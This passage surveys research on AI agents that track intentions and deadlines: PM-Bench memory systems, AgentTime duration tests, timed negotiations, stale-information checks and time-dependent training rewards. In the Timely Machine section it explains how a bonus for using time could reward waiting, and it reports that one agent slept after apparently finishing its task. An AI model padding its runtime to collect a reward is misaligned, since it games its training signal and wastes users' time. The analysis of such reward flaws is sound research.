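| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% | 51.9% → 28.4% |
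| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 64.2% → 40.7% |

Agents also took fewer needless actions with Pro-Memory, at 5 to 10 per 100 steps compared with 23 to 58 without a memory system. On a second benchmark, where agents offer unrequested help with coding and writing, Pro-Memory had the highest F1 score with all five models.

Pro-Memory's lead on PM-Bench is partly due to extra information. For the two Claude models, it received the scorer's feedback after each simulated day and turned it into written advice for later days, which the rival systems could not do. In repeated runs on three models without this feedback, Pro-Memory led the best rival by an average of only 1.9 points.

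Keeping the list from one event to the next also mattered less than one might expect from the design. When Bei and colleagues discarded pending intentions at each new event, the score fell by only about two points on each Claude model. Replacing the messages linked to an intention with the most recent messages lowered Haiku's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its needless actions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking a proposed action against the right evidence.

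Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, leave more of the work to ordinary code. Their system stores each intention as a trigger, an action and a status. Code compares clock times and filters out finished or cancelled intentions, while the model interprets events. The system raised DeepSeek-Chat's PM-Bench score from 67.7% to 82.9%, and a small Gemma model's from 4.2% to 66.2%. Zhao and Wu write that small models can now beat the best published large-model result, but the 65.1% they cite is an average across eight models, and GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1%.

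### Changing the memory or training the model

Almost none of this work trains a model. TriggerBench, Mittal's study and PM-Bench test existing models. Pro-Memory and the system by Zhao and Wu change what the model reads and when it acts, but not its weights, and even Pro-Memory's feedback only adds text.

The exception is the assistant in *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for wearable cameras and microphones. It might notice that the user has run out of oat milk and mention it when they pass a grocery shop hours later. Xu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the model that decides whether to speak, training it on a frontier model's explanations of the correct decisions. The training examples included needs that were still open, needs that a later event had settled, and cases with no need at all. They therefore cover when to stay silent as well as when to speak,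 in line with Yu's advice on training data.

On their benchmark of 1,000 cases, the assistant scored 9.7 F1 points higher than the strongest of 19 alternatives. That margin reflects both the training and a new memory system, so it doesn't show how much the training added. The model learned by imitating written explanations rather than from a reward for acting on time, and its task was to offer useful help rather than to fulfil a duty someone imposed.

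## The negotiation and AgentTime experiments: meeting a deadline

PM-Bench's simulated clock lets an agent think for any length of time without missing an errand. Most deadlines at work are in real minutes or hours, which pass while the model writes and its tools run. To meet one, an agent has to work out how much time is left and how long the remaining work will take, and a language model can't observe either directly.

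### Ten steps and ten minutes

An agent can keep track of a limit in steps, such as F≤3, by counting the entries in its transcript. For a limit in minutes, the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) has to add timestamps to the transcript or offer a clock as a tool. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that a model without these aids can learn from training how long tasks take people, but has no access to its own speed or to the time since it began writing. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's interface and 20 on a consumer graphics card.

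Speed also varies with load on a single machine. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on one chip with a deadline of 45 seconds per answer. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of the answers that involved reasoning arrived in time. With 56 requests, only 1.4% did, although the server's total output tripled. The deadline left time for about 1,500 tokens under the lighter load and about 600 under the heavier one, so a model that had learned to stop at 1,000 tokens would have met the deadline only under the lighter load.

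An agent can also lose time before it learns of a duty. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated an assistant that wrote long documents while urgent emails arrived. When it saw new emails only after finishing a unit of writing, it missed 53% of the email deadlines. Checking at fixed intervals lowered this to 44%, and letting each email interrupt the writing lowered it to 31%.

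### The last moment to start

Suppose a shop's agent must answer each complaint within ten minutes, and a complaint arrives at 10:00. The agent first has to run a report on the customer's orders, which takes four minutes, and then write and send the reply, which takes one. It needs to start the report by 10:05, which is the 10:10 deadline minus the five minutes that both steps take.

| Time | Event | Time left | Work left | Monitor's verdict | Can the agent still comply? |
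|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | complaint arrives | 10 min | 5 min | undecided | yes |
| 10:02 | agent starts updating a stock list | 8 min | 5 min | undecided | yes |
| 10:05 | update is still running | 5 min | 5 min | undecided | only by starting the report now |
| 10:07 | agent starts the report | 3 min | 5 min | undecided | no |
| 10:10 | report is still running | 0 min | 2 min | violated | no |
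| 10:12 | agent sends the reply | – | – | violated | – |

The timestamps make the rule easy to check, since they show that the reply came 12 minutes after the complaint. But the monitor reports the breach at 10:10, five minutes after the agent's last chance to prevent it. The formula includes only the complaint and the answer, so at 10:07 the monitor still treats an answer at 10:09 as possible. A monitor that also accounted for how long the report takes could detect at 10:05 that time was running out, though a useful warning would have to come slightly earlier. If the report sometimes takes seven minutes, the safe starting time becomes 10:02.

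A shield could do the same calculation before each call. At 10:02, it would allow a stock update that takes three minutes and block one that takes four. That removes one cause of lateness, but the shield can't make the agent start the report. If no valid answer arrives by the deadline in the system that Barazandeh and colleagues built for simulated laboratory decisions, software carries out a preset action, such as rejecting the sample. A shop could similarly send an automatic note acknowledging the complaint, though the labelling function would have to define whether such a note counts as an answer.

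### Negotiating against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether agents change their behaviour as time runs out. Two copies of a model, one playing a hiring manager and the other a job candidate, negotiated seven terms of a job offer, such as salary and start date. Each had a private table showing how many points each option for each term was worth. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree. Each message used up the time the model took to produce it plus the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this.

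In one condition, the agents learned only the total time, at the start. In the other, each message they received also gave the seconds left. The table shows how often GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal, with 100 negotiations per cell.

| Time limit | Told the total time only | Also told the time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
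| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a set time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the timed runs, each message took roughly 45 seconds, so even the shortest limit left room for about five messages. Five messages had been enough in 99% of the runs with a turn limit, so the agents had the time and ability to reach a deal. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't exact, because a turn limit doesn't penalize long messages.

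The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered, but it made the odds of their accepting an offer more than six times as high. Two thirds of the negotiations with a countdown still failed. Reminding the agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without giving any numbers, led to more deals than the countdown did. But the reminder was always the same, so an agent that followed it would hurry even with plenty of time left.

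Asking agents to estimate the remaining time themselves had mixed results. It raised the deal rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36%, compared with 24% for the countdown in the same batch of tests. Estimating the time helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did, and it didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. Long reasoning could also use up the time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message, managed only two or three messages per negotiation, and almost never reached a deal. All these models date from 2025.

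### AgentTime: working for a set time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), published in October, tested more recent models. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include coding, computer use and research. In the main test, the researchers asked an agent to work on a task for the whole of a stated period, from 1.25 minutes to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times from scratch, with a different requested duration each time, and could check a clock. In a separate test, each agent predicted how long a task would take and then did it with no requested duration.

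| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error in following a request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Typical error in predicting runtime | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Median prediction | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime with no request | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |

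Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Fable worked 1.9 times longer, Sol 5 times and Astra 12 times. Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, but most of the gap remained when the researchers swapped the harnesses. Having a clock available did not ensure that Fable met a deadline. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds for a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

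A requested duration differs from a deadline because an agent that finishes in three minutes meets a ten-minute deadline but doesn't follow an instruction to work for ten minutes. If it takes 11 minutes, it misses the deadline, but it may have read "a full ten minutes" as a minimum. The share of late runs therefore doesn't show how often these agents would miss deadlines, though it does suggest that short limits are hard for them. On the shortest request for each task, Fable ran over in 79% of runs, Sol in 91% and Astra in about 75%, although Astra's overruns were usually small.

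When an agent has a deadline, overestimating a task's runtime is safer than underestimating it. An agent that expects a four-minute report to take ten minutes will start early or say that it can't finish in time. But roughly a third of Fable's and Astra's predictions were too short.

After a run, agents estimated the elapsed time well if the transcript contained timestamps and other clues. Sol's typical error was about 7% with these clues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4. Compaction could have a similar effect if the summary leaves out when things happened.

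### When an earlier check is out of date

Some time limits restrict how old information can be. A bank might require that a balance check be no more than five minutes old when the agent makes a transfer. A rule that only requires the agent to check the balance before the transfer would accept a check from last week.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice when information may have gone stale. The researchers wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. Each conversation had three versions with different delays before the last question, adjusted to the topic. A long delay was about three hours for a stock price and about three months for an airline's baggage policy. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the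 3,016 versions for which the judges clearly preferred either a new lookup or an immediate answer.

Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, so guessing would score 50%. The best of the 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most a few points. Many models looked things up more often when they saw timestamps, whether or not the information was likely to have changed. The Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

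A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used DPO on five open models with up to eight billion parameters, and required a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the human judges agreed more strongly. All five models improved greatly on 26 scenarios outside the training data, although the paper shows the scores only in a chart. The training data included cases where the model should look again and cases where it should answer directly, the kind of balance Yu recommends for restricted actions.

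### How Timely Machine rewards the use of time

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained Qwen3-8B on deadlines measured in real time. They first fine-tuned it on solutions from larger models, many of which checked a timer while they worked. They then used a form of GRPO with a reward that depends on the finishing time. During training, the timer ran faster or slower at random, so the model couldn't just memorise its own speed.

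For questions with a right answer, the reward for an answer at time t with a limit T is

- 0 if the answer is late,
- 0.1 if it is on time but wrong,
- 0.6 + 0.4 × sin(π/2 × t/T) if it is on time and correct.

The sine term is a bonus for using more of the available time. The limits in the paper are often only seconds long, but the same formula gives these rewards for a ten-minute limit:

| Result | Reward |
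|---|---|
| correct after 2.5 minutes | 0.75 |
| correct after 5 minutes | 0.88 |
| correct after 9 minutes | 0.995 |
| wrong after 5 minutes | 0.1 |
| correct after 11 minutes | 0 |

Giving late answers a reward of zero encourages punctuality, but the bonus can work against it. When all the attempts at a task are correct and on time, GRPO reinforces the slowest. If an agent always answers correctly after five minutes, its reward is 0.88. If it takes nine minutes instead and is late one time in ten, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.995, or about 0.90. Training would favour the slower agent even though it misses a tenth of its deadlines.

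Ma and colleagues included the bonus on the assumption that extra time improves the answer. More time did raise scores in their text games, but it made little difference in their machine learning tasks. An agent could also earn the bonus just by waiting. In AgentTime, Astra sometimes waited even though no such reward was at stake. The researchers reviewed 49 of its punctual runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question, and in 14 of them it slept after apparently finishing.

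Ma and colleagues tested punctuality by measuring how long a model took on each question with no time limit, then allowing it 75% of that time. The table shows the share of answers on time for two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Example solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
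| Examples, then reward for correctness only | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then reward that depends on time | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the example solutions. Rewarding correctness alone then undid much of that improvement, while the time-dependent reward kept it and added a little on two of the three sets. Nearly half the answers were still late. Ma and colleagues didn't train a version without the bonus, so we can't tell from their results whether the bonus helped or hurt punctuality.

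Li and colleagues' results with a simpler reward suggest that the bonus isn't necessary. They also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, but gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer within a stated token budget and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the trained model was correct and within budget 73% of the time, compared with 28% for a version rewarded only for correctness. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 77% against 79%. It also wrote more when the budget was larger, averaging 421 tokens with a budget of 1,000 and 1,409 with a budget of 8,000, although it earned no extra reward for using the whole budget. However, the experiment limited tokens rather than time, and even a short answer can be late if the server is busy.

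*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) does the opposite of Timely Machine and penalizes time in the reward. For customer complaints, a penalty seems to fit better than a bonus, because the customer gains nothing when an agent delays a finished reply. A shop would also want to give late replies some reward, so that an agent that misses the deadline still answers.

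### Training agents to warn in time

An agent that can't meet a deadline can still say so while someone else has time to act. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with limits on tokens, turns and simulated resources. At each step of a recorded run, a model had to estimate how much more of the budget it would need, or declare that it could no longer finish. The five frontier models were usually too optimistic. In runs that went on to fail, they still mostly expected success after using 60% of the budget, and warned of failure only in the last 20%. In the complaint example, the last 20% begins at 10:08, three minutes after the latest time to start the report.

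This optimism seems to contradict AgentTime, where agents mostly predicted longer runtimes than they needed. But AgentTime asked agents before they started how many minutes the work would take, while BAGEN asked them partway through about the remaining budget.

Lin and colleagues improved the warnings by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on examples, which raised its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning then improved its estimates further in a puzzle game, but failed completely without the fine-tuning first. Estimating the amount still needed was harder, and even after both stages the model's predicted range contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. Despite these errors, stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in runs that would have failed, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to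 4.2 percentage points. None of these budgets used a real clock, so an agent trained this way would still need timestamps to warn that a reply due in ten minutes will be late.
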